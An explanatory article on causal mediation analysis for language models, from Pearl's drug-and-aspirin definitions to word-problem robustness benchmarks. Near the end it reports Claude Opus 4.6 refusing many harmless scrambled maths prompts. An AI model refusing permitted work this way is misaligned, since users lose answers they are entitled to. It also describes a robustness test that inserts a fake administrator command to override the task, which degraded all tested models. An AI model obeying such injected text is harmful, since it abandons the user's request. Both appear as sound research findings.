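# Total and Direct Causal Effects of Input Features on Language Model Decisions

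## Total, direct and indirect effects defined

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed most of the theory between the 1980s and the early 2000s to study how treatments affect patients. Around 2020, researchers began applying it to neural networks that process language. In their experiments, the treatment is a change to the text and the outcome is the network's prediction.

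Many of these experiments treat the network as a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list, usually by scoring every label and picking the highest-scoring one. A language model does something more general, giving a probability for each possible continuation of a text. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) notes that classification is the special case in which the possible outputs are the classes. A researcher can use a language model as a classifier by ending the text with a question and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

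Users of a classifier generally want its answer to change when the correct answer changes (sensitivity) and to stay the same when only the wording changes (robustness). How well total and direct effects measure sensitivity and robustness depends on exactly what a researcher holds fixed while changing the text, and the definitions differ on this more than their names suggest.

### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

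The formal definitions came out of epidemiology. James Robins was the first to define direct and indirect effects mathematically, in 1986, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014), although most epidemiological papers of the time mentioned such effects in their discussion sections. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) then showed that adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can give biased results. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) restated the ideas in a notation that covers both linear and non-linear systems.

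Pearl's running example is a drug that acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly, so here one arrow runs from the drug to the disease, and a chain of arrows runs from the drug through the headache and the aspirin to the disease. Aspirin is the mediator. An intervention sets one of these variables to a chosen value from outside, and the variables downstream respond as they normally would. Assigning the drug by coin toss is an intervention on the drug, unlike surveying who happens to take it.

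Which effect a person needs depends on the decision they face. A health service deciding whether to adopt the drug, without changing patients' aspirin habits, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether patients on the drug should take aspirin needs controlled direct effects, each of which compares drug and no drug with everyone on the same fixed dose of aspirin. The doctor needs this comparison at two different doses. A manufacturer that wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches needs what Pearl calls the natural direct effect. This compares drug and no drug while keeping each patient's aspirin at the level it would have had without the drug. A single dose for everyone would not answer the manufacturer's question, because people also take aspirin for other reasons, some more than others.

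Controlled and natural direct effects can differ for the same person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug that works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is zero, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero. If aspirin is fixed at some other level, the drug works, and the controlled direct effect at that level is nonzero.

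Indirect effects have a natural version but no controlled one. Holding the aspirin constant blocks the path through aspirin, but the direct path has no variable on it that could be held constant to block it. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug. Any change in health then comes only through the aspirin.

An older reason for caring about direct effects is robustness. Pearl retells a 1976 example about a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely women in a population are to become pregnant, while its direct effect reflects the biology and should carry over to other populations.

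### The definitions in numbers

A small invented network makes the differences concrete. Suppose a classifier scores film reviews, and its score is the probability of the label "positive". Let x = 0 stand for a review that contains the word "dull" and x = 1 for the same review with "superb" in its place. Inside the network there is a unit m that is off (0) for "dull" and on (1) for "superb", so that m = x whenever nobody interferes. The score is

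f(x, m) = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.3m + 0.3xm.

The word contributes 0.2 by itself and 0.3 by switching on the unit. The last term adds another 0.3 when the word is "superb" and the unit is on. The four possible scores are f(0, 0) = 0.1, f(1, 0) = 0.3, f(0, 1) = 0.4 and f(1, 1) = 0.9. Only 0.1 and 0.9 occur when the model runs normally. Getting 0.3 or 0.4 requires intervening on the unit.

Researchers describe such cases with counterfactual notation. M(x) is the value the mediator takes when the input is x, and Y(x, m) is the output when a researcher sets the input to x and the mediator to m. Y(1, M(0)) is the output for the changed input with the mediator at the value it had before the change, and Y(0, M(0)) is the ordinary output for the original input.

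| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Controlled direct effect (CDE) at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 0.2 at m = 0, 0.5 at m = 1 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

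These are effects for a single input. For a whole dataset, researchers average them over its inputs.

The NDE here equals the CDE at m = 0, because the mediator was 0 before the change. When the mediator starts at different values for different inputs, the average NDE combines several CDEs. Pearl shows that in the simplest models it is their average, weighted by the mediator's distribution before the change.

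Both indirect effects measure what happens when the unit switches on, the pure one with "dull" still in the text and the total one with "superb" already there. Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE) is the pure version, as is the NIE in many papers on language models. In epidemiology, the unqualified term "indirect effect" often refers to the total indirect effect, which *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) split into smaller parts. Someone reading both literatures can therefore find 0.3 and 0.6 reported under nearly the same name.

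### How the parts add up

One identity always holds for outputs that one can subtract. Start from the total effect, then subtract and add the same quantity, Y(1, M(0)):

TE = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] = NDE + total indirect effect.

In the example, 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.6. The derivation does not depend on the form of f, so the identity holds for any network, however non-linear. Pearl equivalently writes the total effect as the NDE of the change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, switching the unit back off for the "superb" review lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so the reverse indirect effect is −0.6, and 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8.

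The sum that many readers expect, NDE plus NIE, gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and leaves 0.3 of the total effect unexplained. The missing piece is the difference between the two indirect effects:

interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

Substituting this into the identity gives VanderWeele's three-way decomposition,

TE = NDE + pure indirect effect + interaction,

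or 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3. The interaction belongs to neither route alone, since it appears only when the word and the unit change together. Convention decides where to put it. If a researcher counts it as indirect, the direct share of the total effect is 0.2 out of 0.8, a quarter. If the researcher counts it as direct, the share is 0.5 out of 0.8, or five eighths.

The controlled direct effect (CDE) and the natural direct effect (NDE) also differ by an interaction term. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* restates a finer, four-way version of VanderWeele's scheme, in which the NDE is the sum of the CDE at some reference level and a "reference interaction". With the unit fixed at 1, the CDE is 0.5 and the reference interaction is −0.3, so the NDE is 0.2. With the unit fixed at 0, its value for the original review, the reference interaction is zero.

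The interaction in the three-way formula vanishes if the mediator does not respond to the input, so that M(1) = M(0). It also vanishes if changing the input shifts the output by the same amount at both values of the mediator. This happens when the output is a function of x plus a function of m, as in a linear model. Without the term 0.3xm, the example has a total effect of exactly 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Over a dataset, interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the average while remaining large for individual inputs. Neural networks are non-linear, so their effects need not be additive. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, called it surprising that their gender-bias measurements were close to additive.

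In the extreme case, the total effect comes entirely from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie about a drug that activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack the disease. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the proteins do nothing without the drug. The total effect is still positive, since patients who take the drug get better.

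The film classifier becomes an example of this case if researchers record only whether its label changes, as 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Suppose it outputs "positive" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Changing the word with the unit held off raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, and switching on the unit with the word unchanged raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, so the label stays "negative" in both cases. Making both changes flips the label. The direct effect and the pure indirect effect are therefore 0, and the total effect is 1. The word still has influence outside the unit even though its direct effect on the label is 0, since changing it with the unit held off tripled the score.

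A change of prediction records whether two labels differ but not the direction of the change, so the additive identity can fail for it. If changing the word flips the label and the unit's response then flips it back, each step counts as 1 but the total counts as 0.

Probabilities and odds (the probability of one answer divided by that of another) retain information that is lost in labels. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had six language models classify whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second. Half of the pairs had predicates such as "laughed", which must be true of each person in a group, and half had predicates such as "pushed a rock", which may be true only of the group together. Five of the six models output "entailment" for all 328 pairs, so a count of changed predictions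 would have been zero for those models. Ban and colleagues therefore measured the total effect as the logarithm of a ratio of odds.

The choice of scale also affects whether the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. Suppose the film classifier's four scores were 0.1 (original), 0.2 (word changed), 0.3 (unit on) and 0.6 (both). Changing the word then doubles the score and turning on the unit triples it, each regardless of the other. On the scale of differences, the total effect of 0.5 includes an interaction of 0.2. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, because log 6 = log 2 + log 3. Ban and colleagues redefined the total, direct and indirect effects to guarantee that the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total. Vig and colleagues divide every effect by the original output, mainly because outputs vary so much between examples. Dividing by a common number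 preserves the identities for a single input but does not remove interactions.

### Why a network permits exact answers

Nobody can observe one patient both with and without a treatment at the same moment. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. A randomised trial can still estimate the average total effect by comparing two groups that differ, apart from chance, only in the treatment. It can estimate controlled direct effects in the same way if it assigns both the drug and the dose of aspirin at random.

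The natural direct effect (NDE) cannot be measured directly because it depends on Y(1, M(0)), the health of a treated patient who takes exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. Once the patient is on the drug, nobody can find out how much that would have been. In a randomised crossover trial, each participant spends one period with the exposure and another without it, but the mediator is not randomised. Robins and Greenland showed that even this design cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

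Pearl set out assumptions that suffice. Investigators need background characteristics such that, among patients who share them, the aspirin a patient would take untreated is independent of how that patient's disease would respond to any given combination of drug and aspirin. In the simplest case, without common causes to adjust for, the NDE then follows from ordinary data:

NDE = Σ over m of [E(Y | x = 1, m) − E(Y | x = 0, m)] · P(m | x = 0),

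where E stands for an average and P for a probability. The assumption connects a patient's behaviour in one hypothetical world with the same patient's response in another. Naimi (2014) and co-authors reviewed a long-running dispute among epidemiologists over such "cross-world" assumptions, and over whether natural effects are worth estimating at all in public health. One demand in this literature is practical. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti argued in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone can explain how to carry out the interventions behind it.

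In a neural network, researchers can compute Y(1, M(0)) directly. They run the original text through the network and store the mediator's value. Then they run the changed text, replace the mediator's value with the stored one when the calculation reaches it, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. The resulting output is Y(1, M(0)). Researchers can run the same text through the same network any number of times under any setting, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. For this reason, Vig and colleagues say that their use of causal language escapes Holland's problem. If a language model draws its answers at random, researchers can use the answer probabilities or switch off the randomness.

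The effects are exact only for inputs that a researcher has actually run. Any claim about other inputs is a statistical estimate, which is why Ban and colleagues test their average total effect for significance. The calculation also does not show that the network would ever enter the intermediate state by itself. In the film example, "superb" with the unit off has a definite score of 0.3, but this combination never occurs unless someone forces it.

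### Editing inputs and editing activations

Before mediation analysis was applied to language models, Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, defined total effects and controlled direct effects for machine-learned predictors such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. One of their examples uses house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices rise with distance from the city's main employment centres, and Zhao and Hastie took this as the total effect of distance because none of the other recorded variables is likely to determine an area's location. To estimate the direct effect, they varied the distance in a trained random forest while holding crime rates and the other attributes constant. The predicted price then fell with distance, though the effect was substantial only very close to the centres. People will apparently pay more to live near work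 when other things are equal, but areas near the centres are usually worse in other ways.

Zhao and Hastie used a random forest to learn about the housing market. This requires the model to approximate the real market well and the analyst to know which variables cause which. Studies of language models examine the model itself, so a model that predicts poorly is as legitimate a subject as one that predicts well. These studies use two experimental approaches, which locate mediators in quite different places.

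One method is to rewrite an input text so that some meaningful property of it changes or stays the same, and then compare the model's answers. The mediator lies outside the network. It is typically the gold label, the dataset's correct answer, which the network never receives. To hold this mediator fixed, researchers choose edits that don't change the correct answer. They report a total causal effect (TCE) from pairs of inputs whose correct answers differ, and a direct causal effect (DCE) from pairs whose correct answers agree. Because the two estimates come from different edits, the identities derived above do not relate them, and subtracting the DCE from the TCE does not yield an indirect effect. This method needs no access to the model's internals, which is useful because, as Dobriban notes, the most powerful generative models in 2025 were available only through queries.

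The other approach edits activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, and requires access to the network's internals. The mediator is then a part of the network, such as a single neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between words) or a whole layer. Vig and colleagues compare a neuron to the aspirin because the input influences the neuron, which then influences the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) generalises the comparison by treating the network's entire computation as a causal diagram in which any component can be a mediator.

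A "direct" effect is then one that bypasses the chosen component, so an effect that is direct with respect to one neuron may pass through thousands of others. The number of effects to define grows quickly when researchers follow several components at once. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes eight versions of each indirect effect, depending on the values at which everything else is held.

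Even with one mediator, the indirect effect can depend on which run is edited. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the output of a normal run minus the output after such a replacement. The replacement value can be taken from another input, averaged over many inputs, or set to zero. Using a fixed value such as zero is like the doctor giving every patient the same dose of aspirin, while using the value from the other input of the pair produces the natural effects. In the film example, patching the unit's "on" value into the run on "dull" raises the score by 0.3, the pure indirect effect. Patching its "off" value into the run on "superb" lowers the score by 0.6, the size of the total indirect effect.

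## Input edits in arithmetic word problems

Arithmetic word problems suit the input-editing approach because anyone can calculate the gold label. A researcher who changes the numbers or the story in a problem can use simple arithmetic to check whether the correct answer has changed too. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2023) used this property to estimate the total and direct causal effects of both the numbers and the text. The models they tested, from GPT-2 to LLaMA, are now several generations old, so the results are historical, but the method applies to any model that gives a numerical answer.

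### The parts of a word problem

In one problem used by Stolfo and colleagues, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more. They divide such a problem into a template T, which is the text with blanks for the numbers, and the operands N, which fill the blanks (12 and 13). The template contains both the operations O and the surface form S. The operations are the arithmetic needed to solve the problem, here a single addition. The surface form is everything in the wording that doesn't affect the arithmetic, such as Mark, the trees and the backyard. Applying the operations to the operands gives the correct result G, which is 25. The model's answer is the prediction R.

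An ideal solver works out the operations from the text, applies them to the operands and reports the result. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the operations O and the operands N to the result G, and from G to the reported answer R. No other arrow points to R. Stolfo and colleagues propose this as a reasonable standard for judging models and do not claim to know how people solve such problems.

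A language model may depart from the standard, so the full diagram adds direct arrows to R. An arrow from N to R would exist if the model had learned to associate certain numbers with certain answers, perhaps because they often occur together in its training text. An arrow from S to R would exist if the model answered differently when a story about trees was replaced by one about shells with the same sum. The wanted paths are N → G → R and O → G → R, which pass through the correct result, G, and the unwanted paths are N → R and S → R. A model is sensitive if it responds strongly along the wanted paths and robust if it responds weakly along the unwanted ones.

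### Four effects from four kinds of edit

To estimate an effect, a researcher redraws one part of the problem at random, holds other parts fixed, and compares the model's answers before and after. The examples in the table come from Stolfo and colleagues, and the correct answers are in brackets.

| Effect | Held fixed | Redrawn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE(N on R) | Text | Operands | 87 candies shared among 29 friends (3) becomes 35 candies among 5 friends (7) |
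| DCE(N → R) | Text and correct result | Operands | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each (130) becomes 65 buildings with 2 each (130) |
| TCE(T on R) | Operands | Text, including the operation | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles (17) becomes Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 (29) |
| DCE(S → R) | Operands and operation | Rest of the text | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts (102) becomes 17 friends on a ride that costs 6 tickets each (102) |

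In Mark's problem, replacing 12 and 13 with 9 and 16 keeps the correct answer at 25, while replacing only the 13 with 20 changes it to 32. Suppose a model's answer changes from 25 to 26 after the first edit. The correct answer is still 25, so in the diagram only the arrow from N to R can account for the change. However, 9 + 16 is also a slightly different calculation from 12 + 13, so it is debatable whether the effect is direct.

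In symbols, let P be the model's probability distribution over answers before the edit and P′ the distribution after it, and let δ be some measure of the difference between them. Each effect is an average of δ(P, P′), and the four differ only in where the replacement comes from:

- TCE(N on R): new operands n′ drawn from P(N)
- DCE(N → R): new operands n′ drawn from P(N | G), the operands that give the same result
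- TCE(T on R): a new template t′ drawn from P(T)
- DCE(S → R): a new template t′ drawn from P(T | O), the templates with the same operations

Taken literally, the definition of TCE(N on R) includes some draws that leave the result unchanged, but in the experiment, Stolfo and colleagues chose the new operands so that the result always changed.

Changing the surface form here means telling a different story about different people and objects, which is a much larger change than a paraphrase. Nothing lies between S and R in the diagram, so the direct effect of the surface form is also its total effect, but researchers can only sample a few of the countless ways to tell a story. They cannot measure the effect of the operation by itself, because changing the operation also changes the wording. For example, turning Mark's addition into a subtraction means writing that he cuts down trees instead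 of planting them. Stolfo and colleagues therefore compare TCE(T on R), which includes the influence of both the operation and the wording, with DCE(S → R) to get a rough sense of how much the operation matters.

### Two measures of change

The simpler choice for δ is the change of prediction, which is 1 if the model's most probable number differs between the two inputs in a pair and 0 if it doesn't. Its average over many pairs is the fraction of pairs in which the answer changed, whether or not either answer was correct.

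The second choice, the relative change in confidence, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answers. Let g be the correct answer before the edit and g′ the correct answer after it. Then

Δ = [P(g) − P′(g)] / P′(g)

Δ′ = [P′(g′) − P(g′)] / P(g′)

and the measure is the average, (Δ + Δ′)/2. When Mark plants 20 trees instead of 13, Δ compares the probability of 25 before the edit with its probability afterwards, and Δ′ does the reverse for 32. Both terms are positive if each answer is more probable in the problem to which it belongs.

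For a result-preserving edit, g and g′ are the same number. Write a for its probability before the edit and b for its probability after. The measure becomes

½ [(a − b)/b + (b − a)/a] = ½ (a − b)(1/b − 1/a) = (a − b)² / (2ab).

This can never be negative, so gains and losses of confidence both count as unwanted change. It depends only on the ratio of a to b, so doubling the probability of the correct answer gives 0.25 whether the rise is from 0.4 to 0.8 or from 0.0004 to 0.0008. Because the difference is squared, small changes give values close to zero, and a rise of 10 per cent gives 0.0045. Large proportional changes give large values because the smaller probability is in the denominator. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.01 gives 46.5.

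The measure involves no such squaring for result-altering edits. If each correct answer is 10 per cent more probable in its own problem than in the other, the measure is 0.1, which is 22 times the 0.0045 that the same shift gives for a result-preserving edit. If probabilities shift by the same factor k in both kinds of edit, the ratio of TCE to DCE is 2k/(k − 1), which is 4 when probabilities double and never falls below 2. The formula therefore accounts for part of any large ratio between the two effects.

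Very large ratios come from small denominators. In a result-altering edit, each denominator is the probability of an answer that is wrong for the problem in question, which can be tiny. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives 25 a probability of 0.04 when Mark plants 13 trees and 0.0004 when he plants 20, and gives 32 a probability of 0.0005 when he plants 13 and 0.03 when he plants 20. The two terms are 99 and 59, and their average is 79. Yet the model never gives the correct answer a probability above 0.04. Its most probable answer could be 12 in both problems, copied from the text, in which case the change of prediction is 0. Averaging over many pairs does not fix this, because a few pairs with tiny denominators can outweigh all the others.

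### The design of the experiment

Stolfo and colleagues took their problems from three existing collections, ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP. They kept problems that ask "how many" and turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is". The model had to give the result as its next token (the unit of text a language model reads and writes), so it could not write out any working. They obtained 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three.

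All numbers were whole and no larger than 300, which limited the computation needed and kept each number to a single token. For most models, the researchers generated 500 pairs per template for each effect, or 218,500 pairs per effect for the two-operand problems, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Budget constraints reduced this to 20 pairs per template, or 8,740 pairs per effect, for GPT-3, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, so the most striking results come from the smaller samples.

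The main comparison covered thirteen GPT models. Five were versions of GPT-2. Four came from the research group EleutherAI: two versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), GPT-J with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. The other four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 called Instruct, Curie, Davinci-002, and Davinci-003, which had all been trained further to follow users' requests (instruction tuning).

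### Larger models and instruction tuning

The outputs of the smallest versions of GPT-2 changed little under any edit. For Distil-GPT-2, the smallest model, Stolfo and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct sum for every pair of operands from 0 to 50. The probabilities were low throughout, but somewhat higher for the round sums 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, regardless of which operands produced them. Arithmetic therefore explained little of this model's stability. The outputs of models from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-Neo changed more, but about as much under edits that preserved the result as under edits that altered it.

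Relative change in confidence and change of prediction give different results for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. On relative change in confidence, the TCE of the operands was 30 times the DCE for GPT-J and 1,000 times the DCE for GPT-NeoX. On change of prediction, the TCE and DCE were close, with a gap of only 5.2 percentage points for GPT-NeoX. The probabilities of correct answers did change with the numbers, but the top answer changed almost as often when it should have stayed the same as when it should have changed. Because of how the confidence measure behaves with small denominators, the 1,000-fold ratio is weak evidence of sensitivity and very little evidence of how often a user would have received a right answer.

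Davinci-003 had a large gap between its total and direct causal effects (TCE and DCE). Measured by change of prediction, the gap was 84 per cent for the operands and 76 per cent for the text. Its DCE for the operands was 0.17, so its TCE must have been close to the maximum of 1. Its answer therefore changed after nearly every operand edit that changed the correct result, and after about one in six that did not. The older models without instruction tuning were more sensitive to changes in the numbers than to changes in the text, whereas Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 were at least as sensitive to the text.

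The Davinci models had the highest DCE on relative change in confidence, despite their low DCE on change of prediction. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these models kept giving the same answer while its probability varied considerably. Under the formula, a confident model that occasionally fails could also produce this result. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.01 in 17 pairs out of 100 and does not change in the rest, the average is 7.9. A much weaker model that halves a tiny probability in every pair scores 0.25. A model can therefore perform well and still have a high DCE on this measure.

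Templates on which models were more accurate tended to have higher total effects and lower direct effects. Stolfo and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if the correct number was among the model's ten most probable, and correlated this accuracy with each effect as measured by the confidence measure. The correlations were 0.24 for TCE(N on R), 0.49 for TCE(T on R), −0.26 for DCE(N → R) and −0.36 for DCE(S → R). All have the expected sign, but even the strongest explains only about a quarter of the variation.

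To find out whether size or instruction tuning caused GPT-3's improvement, the researchers tested Meta's LLaMA models and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. LLaMA splits numbers into separate digits, so they could not use the confidence measure and measured only change of prediction. The gap between TCE and DCE for the operands grew with size across LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Across model families, however, larger models did not always have larger gaps, since the smallest LLaMA had a gap of 9.0 percentage points and the much larger GPT-NeoX had a gap of 5.2.

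Instruction tuning barely changed the gap, which was 9.5 points for Alpaca. Both effects fell, so Alpaca kept its answer more often, whether or not it should have. Alpaca's instruction data consisted of tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, so the comparison does not show whether training on reasoning tasks would help. OpenAI had not published enough about how it trained the Davinci models for anyone to identify why they improved.

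That improvement did not extend to harder problems. When the problems had three operands instead of two, the DCE of the operands for Davinci-003 rose from 0.17 to 0.87, meaning that the model gave different answers in 87 per cent of the pairs whose correct answer was the same. These were still school problems with numbers below 300, so the earlier robustness evidently covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

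### Missing probabilities and familiar problems

The confidence results for GPT-3 are approximations. OpenAI's interface returned only the most probable next tokens, normally five, though the company raised the limit to 100 for the main experiments. If the old answer dropped off the list after an edit that changed the result, Stolfo and colleagues used the probability of the last token on the list instead. The true probability could be no higher than this, so the substitute understated the change. They used the same bound for the new answer if it was missing before the edit. If an answer was missing from the list for its own problem, they set the corresponding term to 0.

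For result-preserving edits, they discarded pairs in which the correct answer was missing from either list. It was missing in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, but the discarded pairs probably include those in which its probability fell sharply, and these would have contributed most to the average. The true DCE of the Davinci models on this measure may therefore be even higher than the published value.

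The framework also assumes that the models were not trained on the test problems, though Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been. Drawing new numbers makes it unlikely that a model could recall a whole problem with its answer. The researchers also deleted the question from each problem, leaving only the story and its numbers. TCE and DCE then became roughly equal, as they would if the models were answering at random. This suggests that the models were not getting the answer from patterns in the rest of the template. They may still have been trained on the templates, however, and a model trained on many of them could appear more robust to changes of story than it would be with new templates.

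### Perturbation tests since 2025

Later researchers have mostly measured accuracy before and after an edit, and none of the 2025 and 2026 tests described below reports a TCE or a DCE. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reprints the framework as a chapter, with GPT-3 Davinci still the most robust and sensitive model. Accuracy tests still give a fair picture of robustness. The stronger models of 2025 and early 2026 rarely fail because of rewording or changes to names and numbers. They remain vulnerable to misleading instructions and unanswerable questions, and smaller models are vulnerable to many other edits as well.

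Much of this work builds on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Mirzadeh and co-authors made from 100 questions in GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school problems. They wrote 50 variants of each question with new names and numbers, tested 25 models and reported that accuracy consistently fell. They took this as evidence that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. Most of these edits change the correct answer, as do the operand edits used to measure a TCE, but the benchmark scores whether the model's new answer is correct, not just whether it changed.

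The evidence for that consistent fall is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with a statistical model that lets difficulty vary by question. Only 8 showed a significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after controlling for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. In those 4, what looked like a failure of reasoning may have been due to a difference in arithmetic difficulty.

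The same concern applies to the operand edits in the earlier study, since 13 × 10 and 65 × 2 have the same result but may not be equally easy for a model. On the other hand, a test of 100 questions can miss a small decline, so a non-significant result does not establish that a model is robust. Długosz and colleagues tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of original and modified GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 97.9 per cent on the originals and 96.6 per cent on the variants. It went from right to wrong in 18 pairs and from wrong to right in 5. Having the model write code did not help. It went from right to wrong in 31 pairs when it wrote a whole program at once, and in 25 when it worked step by step. The differences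 between methods were not statistically significant, and the 1,000 pairs derive from at most 100 original questions, so they carry less information than 1,000 independent pairs would.

Kutakh's counts allow a rough estimate of the TCE. The model answered both problems correctly in 961 of the 1,000 pairs. If the correct results differed in every pair, the model's answer changed in at least those 961, so the TCE measured by change of prediction would be at least 0.96. Davinci-003 already had a TCE near 1 on two-operand problems, so the TCE no longer separates good models from better ones on easy arithmetic. A DCE would be more informative, but it requires pairs with the same correct result, which GSM-Symbolic is not designed to provide.

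Several newer datasets do contain such pairs. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) has 677 of them, made from GSM8K problems by changing characters' names or rewriting "60%" as "60 percent".

A pair counts as a "flip" if the model solves the original and fails on the variant. Every flip is a change of prediction, but a switch from one wrong answer to another is not a flip, so the flip rate is a lower bound on the DCE. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Wan and Zhai, 2025) comes closest to separating the DCE from the TCE. For each advanced problem, it creates some variants that only rename the variables and another that changes the statement and the answer but keeps the same sequence of steps. It too grades answers as right or wrong instead of comparing them with each other.

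Golsefid (2026) ran the broadest test of answer-preserving edits, in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Starting from the 100 GSM-Symbolic questions, Golsefid generated 4,473 tests in seven families, most of them graded by severity. The models tested were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open-weight model Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, misspellings and layout changes well. Irrelevant or padded context caused GPT-4o-mini to fail, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash.

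Conflicting instructions, such as a sentence presented as an administrator's command to override the task, reduced every model's accuracy to below 80 per cent of normal at some level of severity. Golsefid still counts the original answer as correct in these cases. This is reasonable for a mild hint, but an explicit order to disregard the problem arguably changes what the user is asking for.

One of Golsefid's families of edits tests sensitivity by making the question unanswerable, so that the right response changes from a number to a refusal. The four models reliably refused when a problem lacked essential information or cited fabricated evidence, but all of them performed poorly when it rested on an impossible premise, and they tended to calculate an answer anyway. Most robustness tests would miss this failure because they count only an unchanged answer as correct.

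*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 mechanical transformations to harder problems, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The transformations included reversing words, interleaving two problems and laying the text out in a zigzag. Where necessary, the prompt explained how to decode the result. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B, both open-weight models.

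These edits preserve the answer but add a decoding task, so the drops in accuracy partly reflect difficulty with decoding. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 99 per cent on the 2024 problems when the text snaked across the page in rows and 65 per cent when it snaked in columns. All the models handled word substitutions comparatively well. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent on average, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues tentatively attribute these refusals to its safety filters. A DCE based on change of prediction would need a rule to separate refusals from mathematical errors.

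Robustness to rewording also appears in Bangla. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a group of mostly open-weight models reached accuracy of up to 91.82 per cent on reworded problems, but stayed below 80 per cent when the edit added an operation or converted whole numbers into decimals or fractions. As when Davinci-003 was given a third operand, making the calculation harder lowered accuracy more than changing the words did.

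Good average results can hide failures on particular problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a planned competition in which entrants must predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. The organisers report that their templates can generate variants that systematically mislead leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. Because they set out to find misleading variants, their examples show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

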